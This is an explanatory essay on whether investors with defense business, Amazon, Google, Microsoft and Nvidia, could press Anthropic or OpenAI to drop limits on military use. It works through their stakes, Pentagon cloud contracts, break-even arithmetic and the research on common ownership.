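# Whether investors with defense business can constrain an AI lab's safety governance

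## The labs, their cloud investors and the limits on military use

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are American companies that build large AI models. Both need enormous amounts of computing power, and both have sold stakes to the companies that supply it: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. These suppliers also do business with the US military, which also buys AI models.

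The labs limit what customers may do with their models, and some of those limits apply equally to soldiers and intelligence officers. A lab that refuses a military request may therefore annoy a customer its investors care about. Those investors might have a motive to change the lab's decision but no means of doing so, or they might have both and never have acted. Much of the public argument assumes that investors with a motive have actually interfered, so it helps to consider motive, means and actual use separately.

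A lab's safety governance consists of the people, rules and procedures that determine which models it releases, what customers may do with them, and what safety commitments it makes.

### Why labs sell stakes to their suppliers

In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), its February announcement of a $110 billion funding round, OpenAI said it needed compute (computing power), distribution and capital to meet demand. A big cloud company has all three, because it owns data centers, already has many business customers and has cash. Amazon promised $50 billion of the round and Nvidia $30 billion, and the remaining $30 billion came from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. The announcement also covered a partnership with Amazon and a supply of Nvidia computing.

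Anthropic's needs look much the same. When Anthropic (2026) announced its own funding round in May, it listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity with Amazon and five more with Google and the chip designer Broadcom. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the company's final prospectus, Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Few investors can help pay for that, and those who can are often the companies selling Anthropic the capacity.

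A strategic investor is a company that buys a stake partly to help its own business. A financial investor wants the stake to gain value and has no other business that depends on the lab. Anthropic has many financial investors. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, lists venture capital firms such as Sequoia and Lightspeed, along with sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. If Anthropic loses a military contract, the loss affects a firm like Sequoia through the value of its stake, but it might also hurt a strategic investor's own business.

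*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft's profit from OpenAI's business is smaller, since Microsoft has to build and run the computers. Still, the revenue from that one quarter nearly equals everything Microsoft had paid into OpenAI by the end of 2025.

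Nvidia's case is a little different, because it sells chips to the whole industry. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to October 25, 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, 2026). Critics call this circular financing, because Nvidia gives a lab money that the lab or its cloud provider then spends on Nvidia's chips. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that the company is "double exposed," since a slump in AI spending would hit both its chip sales and its shareholdings.

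Some of these investors also compete with the labs. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon has a family of models called Nova. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler describes the investors' stakes as "clear hedges" on their internal AI work and a way to counter rivals' similar deals. Anthropic warns shareholders in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft simultaneously invest in it, buy from it, resell its models and compete with it, and that the resulting conflicts of interest are hard to foresee or mitigate.

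A strategic investor can want several things from a lab at once, and these may conflict. Amazon gains when Claude sells well, because it owns part of Anthropic and takes a fee on Claude sales through its cloud. It also gains, though less, when a customer picks Nova. Its military business adds another interest to these.

### Who owns what

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. The final prospectus gave Amazon 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The slightly higher figures still in circulation, 14.7% and 13.7%, come from a preliminary filing two days earlier, before the price and number of shares were final. The final percentages leave out the extra shares that the underwriters (the banks selling the stock) had an option to buy, and those shares dilute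 both stakes slightly. Both stakes consist entirely of Class N stock, which carries no ordinary vote.

Amazon still holds convertible notes, which are loans to Anthropic that can turn into stock. Converting all of them would raise its stake in the company to 23.6%.

The sums Amazon and Google paid are small beside what the stakes are now worth. At the listing price, Amazon's shares came to about $161 billion and Google's to about $147 billion. Lichtenberg puts their joint paper gain at roughly $260 billion. (Anyone who divides Amazon's $161 billion by Anthropic's reported valuation of $1.5 trillion will get less than 11%. The ownership percentages count stock already issued, while the valuation presumably also counts options and notes that could become stock.)

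Nvidia and Microsoft hold much less of Anthropic than Amazon and Google do. Nolan reports that Nvidia committed $10 billion and Microsoft $5 billion in late 2025. Both then bought more shares in a $26 billion private sale that accompanied the listing. Nvidia bought $10 billion worth, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, that purchase alone is about 0.9% of the company. Google bought another $10 billion. Zinner reports that the chipmaker AMD bought $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, which leaves about $2.5 billion for Microsoft and two other chip companies combined.

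At OpenAI the order is reversed, with Microsoft holding a far larger stake than Amazon. Microsoft held about 27% at the end of 2025, having paid in $11.7 billion of a promised $13 billion, according to Game Industry Library's summary of Microsoft's quarterly filing (2026). OpenAI has sold a lot of new stock since then, so the share may now be lower. Amazon invested later and paid much more for its smaller stake. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* relays a *Financial Times* report of July 31, 2026 that Amazon had completed its $50 billion investment and held roughly 5%. Amazon paid $15 billion in February and $35 billion in the summer, according to 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report that puts OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion. Fifty billion dollars is closer to 6% of that valuation, so "roughly 5%" is imprecise.

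If Nvidia paid its full $30 billion at the February price, it would have bought about 3.6% of OpenAI. Control of OpenAI rests with a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, not with any of these companies. The foundation held interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

The table shows these stakes and each investor's place on the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), the Pentagon's main contract for buying commercial cloud computing.

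| Investor | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI | Place on JWCC | Sources for the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% (November 2026); about $18 billion paid in | About 5% (July 2026); $50 billion paid in | Yes | Lichtenberg; Insider Monkey |
| Google | 13.4% (November 2026); about $33 billion paid in | – | Yes | Lichtenberg |
| Microsoft | $5 billion committed in 2025, and at most about $2.5 billion more at the listing | About 27% (December 2025); $11.7 billion paid in | Yes | Nolan; Zinner; Game Industry Library |
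| Nvidia | $10 billion committed in 2025, and $10 billion more at the listing | $30 billion announced in February 2026 | No | Nolan; Technopolis News; OpenAI |

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both labs. If the military drops one lab and turns to the other, an investor in both may lose less than it first appears, and might even gain overall.

### What the investors sell to the military

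An investor's defense exposure is the revenue, contracts and goodwill it stands to gain or lose with the military. Contracts are easier to measure than goodwill, and the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) has the best public record of them.

The Pentagon first awarded a $10 billion cloud program called JEDI to Microsoft alone, then canceled it after Amazon fought the award in court, as Axelrod recounts in *Alphabet, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon to Build Pentagon Cloud*. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave places on the replacement program to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

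The $9 billion usually reported for JWCC is a ceiling shared by the four companies. The Pentagon committed no money when it made the award, RTTNews reported. It commits money order by order, in a program due to run until June 2028. Bloomberg Government's *New Pentagon Cloud Program Will Eat Into Vendors’ Revenue* reports that the companies must compete for every order. The Pentagon guaranteed each of them only $100,000, according to Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*.

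Orders have still grown quickly. Fierce Network reported a total of $621 million, MeriTalk (2025) reported $2.7 billion, and Perez, a reporter at MeriTalk, later gave a figure of more than $3.9 billion, apparently as of the end of fiscal 2025. These totals probably exceed the money paid so far. The Pentagon's spokesman described the $621 million as a "total lifecycle amount," meaning the value of the orders over their whole term, and the later totals may be calculated the same way.

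The Pentagon does not usually disclose how much of this went to Amazon and how much to Google. Its spokesman refused to give Fierce Network a breakdown by company, citing operational security and competition. Splitting the $3.9 billion evenly would give each company a little under $1 billion over nearly three years, but there is no reason to expect an even split.

However the money is split, the amounts are modest for companies of this size. The $10 billion that OpenAI brought Microsoft in one quarter exceeds the entire JWCC ceiling. But JWCC is only one contract. The cloud companies also sell to intelligence agencies and to defense contractors that use commercial clouds for their own military work.

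A good part of the JWCC work is secret. A Pentagon official told MeriTalk that about half of the $2.7 billion in orders was for unclassified work, about 30% for classified work and 10% for top-secret operations. Those figures leave about 10% unaccounted for. Secret work needs a classified cloud region, which is a group of data centers cut off from the public internet, with cleared staff and government approval to hold secrets. Amazon has run such regions for years, and Microsoft sells one called Azure Government Secret. ExecutiveBiz reported that in December 2025 the Navy ordered Google and Oracle services that go up to Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's grade for secret data. Because a model has to run where the data is, a lab that wants its model used on secret material will usually have to put it inside a classified cloud owned by another company, often one of the lab's shareholders.

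In September 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which buys and runs much of the military's computing, asked companies for offers on a larger successor contract worth up to $21.6 billion, according to *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026). *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that the agency also hopes to buy from more companies than the big four. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would then be competing for more money with less certainty of getting a share, at a time when the Pentagon and the labs have been arguing about military use.

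Nvidia is not a JWCC contractor. The military gets much of its Nvidia computing through other companies' clouds and servers, so Nvidia's defense exposure is indirect and hard to quantify.

### What a limit on military use is

A lab's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its models. Much of it is in a public document that applies to customers in general. For a customer as important as the military, the lab may also negotiate contract terms that are looser or tighter than the public rules. For instance, a lab might forbid using its model to pick and attack targets without a human decision. The military may instead ask for an all-lawful-uses clause, which would let it use the model for any legal purpose, regardless of the lab's usage policy.

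Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a company's board of directors has authority over its business, and boards leave most of that business to executives. Typically the policy and legal staff draft the rules on military use, senior managers settle the hard cases, and the board can overrule them. Shareholders vote on directors, mergers and changes to the company's charter, but not on usage policies. An investor who dislikes a limit on military use therefore has to influence the people who set it, through the choice of directors or through something the lab needs from the investor.

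Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." OpenAI's commercial arm is also a public benefit corporation. Directors of any Delaware company must inform themselves properly and put the company ahead of their own interests. In a public benefit corporation, they can also turn down profitable work for the sake of the public purpose, as long as the decision is informed, disinterested and not plainly unreasonable, but the law does not require them to. Stockholders with a large enough holding can sue if the directors fail to balance these interests,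 but members of the public cannot.

Safety governance covers both model releases and limits on military use, but the two decisions differ. Before releasing a model, a lab can test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold up. The lab can make the release decision alone, and the decision applies to nearly every customer. A military limit concerns what one customer does with a model that may work perfectly. Tests can show that a model is too unreliable to choose targets, but they cannot settle whether a reliable one should be allowed to.

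The military can also respond to a lab's limits in ways that ordinary customers cannot. In 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from some or all defense work. A federal court in California ruled on August 27 that the declaration was unlawful retaliation, according to the timeline in AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

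An investor's interests also differ between the two decisions. A cloud company that resells a lab's models loses sales when the lab withholds one, even if the company has no military customers. Its defense business matters mainly when the lab refuses the Pentagon.

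## How defense revenue changes what an investor wants from a lab

A lab that refuses a military request may reduce both the value of its cloud investors' stakes and the revenue from their own military contracts. Which loss matters more to an investor depends on the size of its defense business relative to its stake in the lab. For Amazon, one is much larger than the other.

### The break-even condition

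Suppose the Pentagon objects to a limit in a lab's usage policy. Let D be the profit that an investor would lose on its own defense business if the lab kept the limit. Let L be the fall in the lab's total value if the lab dropped it, perhaps because customers trusted the lab less or some of its staff left. An investor who owns a fraction s of the lab bears only that fraction of the fall, so it gains from dropping the limit when

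D > s × L

A lab's value reflects all the profit people expect it to make, so D has to include defense profit from future years too. It should include only profit that depends on the limit. If the lab's refusal makes the Pentagon ten percentage points more likely to cancel a contract, only a tenth of that contract's profit belongs in D.

Dividing both sides by s gives L < D/s, so an investor with defense business will accept any loss to the lab smaller than D/s. An investor with no defense business has a D of zero, so it wants the limit kept whenever dropping it would cost the lab money. If the loss is between zero and D/s, the investor with defense business wants the limit dropped and the other shareholders want it kept.

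For Amazon, s is 14.6%. D is much harder to estimate. Washington Technology's *2026 Top 100* (2026), a ranking of federal contractors, lists $277 million of defense revenue for Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). That is about 0.04% of Amazon's total revenue of $716.9 billion. Amazon's overall profit margin is about 11%. Cloud computing has higher margins than retail, so a third is a rough but reasonable guess for the margin on defense work.

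The table uses that guess and then three much more generous ones. Anthropic's value here is $1.1 trillion, which is what its issued shares were worth at the listing price.

| What Amazon would lose if Anthropic kept the limit | D | Break-even loss to Anthropic (D/s) | As a share of Anthropic's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of its current defense revenue, for ten years | $0.9 billion | $6 billion | 0.6% |
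| All of its current defense revenue, for ten years | $2.8 billion | $19 billion | 1.7% |
| The whole $9 billion ceiling of the Pentagon's cloud contract, JWCC | $9 billion | $62 billion | 5.6% |
| The whole $21.6 billion ceiling of JWCC's planned successor | $21.6 billion | $148 billion | 13.4% |

In the first row, Amazon would want Anthropic to drop the limit only if doing so reduced Anthropic's value by less than 0.6%. The last two rows are deliberately unrealistic, since they assume that Amazon wins all of its competitors' orders and that all the revenue is profit. Even then, Amazon would rather keep the limit if dropping it reduced Anthropic's value by 15%.

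Liverance (2026), in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion*, calculates that each $1 change in Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon. Ten years of AWS's defense revenue, before costs, is therefore worth about as much to Amazon as a $1.43 rise in Anthropic's $83 share price.

The $277 million may well be too low. Washington Technology does not explain in its listing how it calculated the figure, and some recent awards are large by comparison. In January 2026 the Air Force gave AWS a cloud contract worth $581 million that runs through 2028, according to Channel Insider's *AWS Takes Flight With $581M Air Force Cloud Contract* (2026). In April the Missile Defense Agency placed an order worth up to $398 million over two years and seven months, according to a contract record from HigherGov (2026). If the military spent both amounts in full and at an even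 pace, AWS would receive roughly $350 million a year from the two awards.

However, awards of this kind overstate what the military has committed. HigherGov's record for the missile defense order showed a backlog of $384 million, of which the agency had funded only $9 million. Sweetspot's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* puts the money obligated under JWCC at $743.9 million across all four cloud companies, compared with $3.9 billion in reported orders.

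AWS also sells to companies that work for the military, and figures for direct contracts don't include those sales. *AWS Spending Billions on Public Cloud and AI Efforts* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that AWS announced specialized infrastructure for defense contractors in June. Nobody outside Amazon can say how much these sales add, but the third row of the table is about ten times the first, which leaves room for a very large error.

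Two other facts make Amazon care more about Anthropic's financial health than its 14.6% stake implies. The value of Amazon's convertible notes presumably rises and falls with the shares, so the true s is closer to 23.6%, Lichtenberg's figure for full conversion. Anthropic is also a far bigger customer than the military. Liverance puts Anthropic's minimum spending with AWS at about $11 billion a year, or 6% of AWS's sales at their current rate. That is about 40 times Amazon's defense revenue in Washington Technology's ranking.

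A small shareholder has more reason to put its defense business ahead of the lab. An investor that owned 1% of Anthropic and had $2.8 billion of defense profit at risk would want the limit dropped even if that cost Anthropic up to $280 billion, a quarter of the company's value. On this arithmetic, the investors to worry about are those with a small stake and a large military business. Amazon's enormous stake weakens its motive to sacrifice the lab to protect its own defense contracts, though the size of that stake is what alarms most people.

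### When the limit itself costs the lab money

All of this assumes that dropping the limit would lower the lab's value. If it would raise the value instead, L is negative and every shareholder would gain financially from dropping the limit, whether or not they have defense business. For example, if keeping the limit costs Anthropic 1% of its value, or $11 billion, Amazon's share of that loss is $1.6 billion, and Amazon would gain from dropping the limit even if it had never sold anything to the military. An investment fund with 1% of Anthropic and no defense business would gain $110 million.

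It isn't clear which case Anthropic is in. *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) puts the Pentagon contract Anthropic lost early in 2026 at about $200 million, or roughly 1% of its annual revenue at the time. The supply-chain risk designation threatened much more revenue, because on a broad reading any company that did business with the military would have had to stop using Anthropic's products. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in a court filing that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars."

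*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the designation in September, a month after the California court had ruled for Anthropic. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended.

On the other side, Mathews reports that Anthropic's app became the most downloaded in both the Apple and Android stores in the days after the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI instead. Anthropic also told her that it had a record number of sign-ups in one day. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion by June, according to Nolan. The worst fears of March, when Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) described all the money Anthropic had raised from investors as in danger, therefore did not come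 true. The rise doesn't show whether L is positive or negative, though, because Anthropic's coding product was selling extremely well in those months, and the company might have been worth still more without the dispute.

Anthropic's own investors disagreed about its public dispute and the resulting loss of a contract. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital told Mathews that the affair would be a "net positive," with "contracts lost but millions of supporters won." J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds did not expect losing one contract to do the business real harm, but he was unhappy that the argument had become public and thought Anthropic should be realistic about America's adversaries. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position.

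These were financial investors, and some of them still disliked Anthropic's stance. So if Amazon urged Anthropic to compromise, that alone would not show that Amazon was protecting its defense contracts, because it might only be worried about the value of its stake in Anthropic. Evidence of a conflict of interest would have to show Amazon pressing for a concession that a shareholder without defense business would reject.

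### How much weight a lab's managers would give to Amazon's profit

So far the arithmetic covers only what an investor wants. The lab's managers make the decision, and they may not care what Amazon earns from the military. Economists have a standard way to measure how much the managers would care. It comes from research on common ownership, in which the same investor holds stakes in several firms whose decisions affect one another's profits. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) analyzes how such stakes affect competition, and it separates the right to a share of a firm's profit from influence over the firm's decisions.

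In models of this kind, a firm's managers try to please its owners, and they try harder to please the owners with more control. Call the lab f and another firm g. Owner i receives a fraction βᵢf of the lab's profit and a fraction βᵢg of the other firm's profit. The control weight γᵢ is the importance that the lab's managers attach to owner i. Adding up over all the owners, an extra dollar of profit at the other firm counts for Σγᵢβᵢg in the managers' eyes, and an extra dollar at the lab counts for Σγᵢβᵢf. The profit weight, κ, is the first divided by the second:

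κ = Σγᵢβᵢg / Σγᵢβᵢf

If κ is 0.5, the lab's managers will give up as much as 50 cents of the lab's profit to earn the other firm a dollar.

Control weights are hard to set because nobody can observe them. A common shortcut, called proportional control, sets each owner's weight equal to its ownership share. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), a paper on the lithium supply chain, gives a simple case. Two owners each hold half of a producer, and one of them also owns all of a second firm. The numerator is ½ × 1 and the denominator is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½, so κ is 1. The producer's managers therefore value the second firm's profit as much as the producer's, even though one of the producer's two owners gets nothing from the second firm.

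For Anthropic, the shortcut would give a κ of about 3.7 for Amazon's profit if Amazon's 14.6% and Google's 13.4% carried votes in proportion, if Amazon kept all the profit from its own business, and if the other 72% of the shares were split into tiny holdings. The numerator is 0.146 × 1. The denominator is 0.146² + 0.134², or about 0.0393, because the squares of the tiny holdings add almost nothing.

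Taken literally, this would mean Anthropic's managers would give up $3.70 of their own company's profit to earn Amazon one dollar. Amazon would bear 54 cents of that cost and gain 46 cents overall. Google would lose 50 cents, and everyone else would lose $2.66 between them.

The calculation gives the small shareholders practically no influence because none of them is big, which is hard to believe when together they own nearly three-quarters of the company. In real companies, investment funds vote large blocks of shares on behalf of many small savers. Directors also have to act in the company's interest, and shareholders can sue if they hand its money to one investor. If the other 72% acted as a single owner with no interest in Amazon's profit, the denominator would rise to about 0.56, and κ would fall to 0.26. That drop comes entirely from the assumption about how the other shareholders act,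 since nothing about Amazon changes.

*Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* notes that weights can exceed one and calls proportional control an approximation. O'Brien (2019), who helped devise the framework, gives a stronger warning in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, describing an "unsettled state of knowledge about how ownership translates into control."

The profit weight is also consistent with the break-even condition. Managers who follow the formula drop the limit when κ × D exceeds L. If Amazon alone controlled Anthropic, κ would be 1/0.146, or about 6.8, and the rule would become Amazon's own condition, D > s × L. The weight of 3.7 is a compromise between the 6.8 that Amazon would choose and the zero that Google would choose. After a complete merger, κ would be 1, because the same owners would bear every gain and loss. An investor that controls a lab but owns little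 of it can therefore do the lab more damage than an outright buyer would.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary vote, so both companies' control weights are zero. That makes the numerator of the fraction zero, and therefore κ as well. (An investment fund that held voting shares in Anthropic as well as shares in Amazon would restore a small positive weight.) In this model, however much Amazon wants the limit gone, Anthropic's managers will drop it only if doing so is good for Anthropic.

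### What the formula leaves out

An investor with a zero in the formula has no influence through votes, but it can still have influence through its other dealings with the lab. The economists Hunold and Schluetter modeled firms that own part of their suppliers or customers, allowing for "less formal means of influence" alongside control rights. In their model, either kind of influence makes the target firm take the investor's aims into account, much as if the target owned part of the investor. A supplier with no votes could therefore have a κ above zero, but the ownership figures alone would not show this.

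One such means is a contract. Amazon could offer Anthropic cheaper computing in return for dropping the limit. If Anthropic's managers cared only about money, they would want at least L to cover the lost value. A payment of exactly L would leave the value of Anthropic and of Amazon's shares in it unchanged, and Amazon would gain D minus L. So the deal makes sense for Amazon only if D is greater than L, a condition much harder to meet than D > s × L. Even with all its current defense revenue at stake for ten years, Amazon would pay no more than $2.8 billion, about 0.25% of Anthropic's value.

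Threats could be cheaper, since an investor never has to carry out a threat that works. If Amazon could harm Anthropic more than dropping the limit would, a lab interested only in money would give in. But Amazon would bear part of that harm as a shareholder. Damage of $20 billion to Anthropic would cost Amazon $2.9 billion on its shares, a little more than ten years of its defense revenue, before counting any lost cloud sales. Anthropic's managers can work this out too, and might well refuse to believe the threat. A milder threat is easier to believe. A lab that expects to need more computing power next year may be reluctant to annoy its supplier, even if the supplier has never mentioned the military.

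The formula also leaves out the managers' own views. Anthropic's leaders may believe that a limit on autonomous weapons is right and keep it even if that hurts the company. If keeping the limit is worth M to the managers, they will drop it only when κ × D is greater than L + M. Hable expressed a similar view when he told Mathews that Anthropic had done the right thing even if it lost money by it. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may take such a view within limits. M can also be negative, because some managers are eager to work with the military and would drop a limit without investor pressure. M may matter more than any other term in the inequality, but its value isn't in the share register or the prospectus.

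### Owning a stake in both labs

When one lab refuses a term in a military contract and its rival accepts it, some of the first lab's lost business goes to the rival. An investor in both, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia, recovers part of its loss through its stake in the rival.

For each dollar of profit that Anthropic loses by refusing defense work, Amazon loses 14.6 cents. If the whole dollar moves to OpenAI, Amazon recovers roughly a third of that loss through its stake of about 5% in OpenAI. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and perhaps 1% of Anthropic, so it would profit from the same shift, losing about 1 cent and gaining about 27.

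Google may have even more to gain, because its own models compete with Claude and it keeps all the profit from them. It loses 13.4 cents on each dollar that leaves Anthropic, so it gains overall if more than about one in seven of those dollars goes to Gemini.

The rival's acceptance can also protect the investor's defense business. If Anthropic's model is off limits, a cloud company can offer its military customers OpenAI's instead and still rent out the computers. D then shrinks to the harm from being associated with the lab that refused, which could still be large. Officials might hold the investment against Amazon when they award cloud contracts, and a rule that made contractors give up Claude would hurt Amazon directly, since it sells Claude to its cloud customers.

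Leaving such retaliation aside, a stake in both labs gives an investor a reason to leave the refusing lab alone. It offers less reassurance to anyone who wants limits on military access to AI across the industry. If both labs refused, the investor's military customers would have no substitute, and its motive to get one of them to give way would be strongest. Amazon would prefer that OpenAI concede, because it loses about 5 cents for each dollar of value lost at OpenAI and 14.6 cents for each dollar lost at Anthropic. Once OpenAI had conceded, Amazon would have much less reason to press Anthropic.

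Customers can also move in the other direction. Within days of the Pentagon's deal with OpenAI, Anthropic had a record day for sign-ups, according to Mathews. An investor in both labs was partly protected against customers moving either way.

The profit weight, which is the value managers place on a dollar of a rival's profit, gives a similar result. If Amazon's shares in Anthropic carried votes, the simplified calculation that produced 3.7 would imply that Anthropic's managers value a dollar of OpenAI's profit at about 19 cents, counting only Amazon's holdings. They would mind losing the Pentagon's business to OpenAI slightly less and would compete slightly less hard for other customers. Without votes, the profit weight is also zero.

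## What research on overlapping and conflicted shareholders has found

The profit weight describes what managers would do if they served their owners' whole portfolios. Economists can't observe it directly, so they look for its effects on measurable outcomes such as airline fares and executives' pay. Other researchers have studied shareholders whose business interests conflict with their investments, which is closer to Amazon's position at Anthropic.

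### Higher fares on commonly owned routes

When an airline cuts its fares to win passengers, its rivals lose money. An investor that owns shares in every airline on a route bears those losses too, and would usually prefer that none of them cut fares. Such overlap is common. At the end of 2016, the seven largest shareholders of American Airlines together held 49.55% of it, and all seven were also among the ten largest shareholders of Southwest. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017) tested whether passengers pay more because of this overlap in *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership*.

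Antitrust authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared market shares, on a scale that runs up to 10,000. Azar and colleagues added a second term for common ownership, which economists call the MHHI delta:

MHHI delta = 10,000 × Σ sⱼ × sₖ × κⱼₖ

Here sⱼ and sₖ are the market shares of two different airlines on a route, and κⱼₖ is the profit weight airline j puts on airline k. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each direction. If two airlines each have half a route and a profit weight of 0.5, the HHI is 5,000 and the MHHI delta is 2,500. The average delta across US routes in 2014 was also about 2,500. Under the 2010 US merger guidelines, regulators presumed that a merger would probably increase market power if it added more than 200 points to the HHI in an already concentrated market.

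Azar and colleagues took fares from a government sample of 10% of US airline tickets between 2001 and 2014, which gave them over a million observations, each of one airline on one route in one quarter. They compared the same airline on the same route at different times, so a route that is always expensive could not distort the result. They also controlled for ordinary concentration, fuel costs, local incomes and competition from low-cost airlines. Fares on the average route were about 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners, a large effect in an industry whose net profit margin in 2015 was 4%.

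Investors might buy airline shares because they expect fares to rise, so Azar and colleagues tested the effect of common ownership using BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. Airline shares were a small part of both portfolios, so BlackRock is unlikely to have made the purchase because of fares. Fares rose more on routes where the purchase increased common ownership more. By this test, common ownership may have raised fares by 10% to 12% in total, and BlackRock's purchase by itself raised the average fare by about half a percent.

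### The dispute over the airline results

Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argue that the correlation is probably spurious. The MHHI delta depends on market shares as well as ownership, and market shares and fares affect each other. For instance, an airline that becomes more popular on a route may both gain passengers and raise its fares. Dennis and colleagues therefore calculated two placebo versions of the measure. The version with real market shares and invented ownership was still correlated with higher fares, but the version with real ownership and artificial market shares was not.

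Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”*, replied that the placebo meant to hold market shares fixed had not done so. When an airline left a route, Dennis and colleagues set its share to zero but left the other airlines' shares unchanged. Suppose three equal airlines serve a route and each puts a weight of κ on each of the others' profits. When one airline leaves, the placebo falls by two-thirds, from 2/3 κ to 2/9 κ, although no shareholder has bought or sold anything. Azar and colleagues built a version that follows only pairs of airlines present on a route in two consecutive quarters. This version was associated with higher fares, and the estimated effect was larger than in their original paper.

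This reply's arithmetic is hard to dispute, but Dennis and colleagues also had objections that don't depend on the placebo. At least one major airline was in bankruptcy during half of the quarters, and Azar and colleagues had assumed that a bankrupt airline's shareholders kept both their control and their claim on its profits. Without that assumption, the correlation became much weaker. But in their original paper, Azar and colleagues had found similar estimates after leaving out the bankruptcy quarters, so the result seems to depend on how researchers handle those quarters.

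The objection about control matters more for AI labs. Azar and colleagues assumed that shareholders influence managers through votes. When Dennis and colleagues assumed instead that investors influence managers by talking to them or threatening to sell their shares, whether or not those shares carry votes, the correlation between common ownership and fares was no longer statistically significant. Amazon and Google have only this informal kind of influence as shareholders in Anthropic. The insignificant result doesn't prove that informal influence is weak, but the original airline study, even if correct, gives little reason to think that non-voting shareholders change a company's decisions.

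The comparison is also loose because BlackRock wants the airlines' combined profits to be high and has no airline of its own to protect, whereas Amazon keeps all the profit from its defense business. The airline research is more relevant to investors that own stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, because those labs compete with each other, as the airlines do.

### Predictions that are too strong

In *Common Ownership in America*, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson calculated the profit weight for every pair of companies in the S&P 500 from 1980 to 2017. The average rose from just over 0.2 to almost 0.7, mainly because more people invested in index funds and other diversified portfolios. If managers had followed these weights, the average company in 2017 would have given up almost 70 cents of its own profit to earn another company in the index a dollar.

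Some weights were higher than 1, which would give managers a reason to move profit from their own company to another, a practice economists call tunneling. Taken literally, the theory implies that over 10% of S&P 500 companies were doing this by 2017. Backus and colleagues consider these predictions "unrealistically strong" and conclude that economists don't understand well enough how owners influence managers. They know of no worked-out theory of shareholder voting that leads to proportional control, the usual assumption.

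They also split the profit weight into two factors:

κ = cos(β_f, β_g) × √(IHHI_g / IHHI_f)

The cosine measures how similar the owners of firms f and g are, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical ownership. IHHI is the sum of the owners' squared stakes in a firm, so it is high when a few investors own most of it. Between a third and a half of the variation in profit weights came from differences in ownership concentration, and the rest came from overlap.

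The split helps to explain why proportional control would give Amazon's profits the odd weight of 3.7 at Anthropic if Amazon's and Google's shares carried votes. The overlap factor is only about 0.74, but the concentration factor is about 5, because Amazon's business has a single owner in that calculation while most of Anthropic's shares are in tiny holdings. A weight of 3.7 implies tunneling, which is no more believable for Anthropic than for the S&P 500.

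Some shareholders do vote to benefit their other holdings, though. Backus and colleagues cite research by Matvos and Ostrovsky, who found that institutional investors supported takeovers that seemed to reduce the value of their shares in the buyer if they gained enough on their shares in the target. Critics fear similar behavior from Amazon, but unlike those investors, Amazon has no vote.

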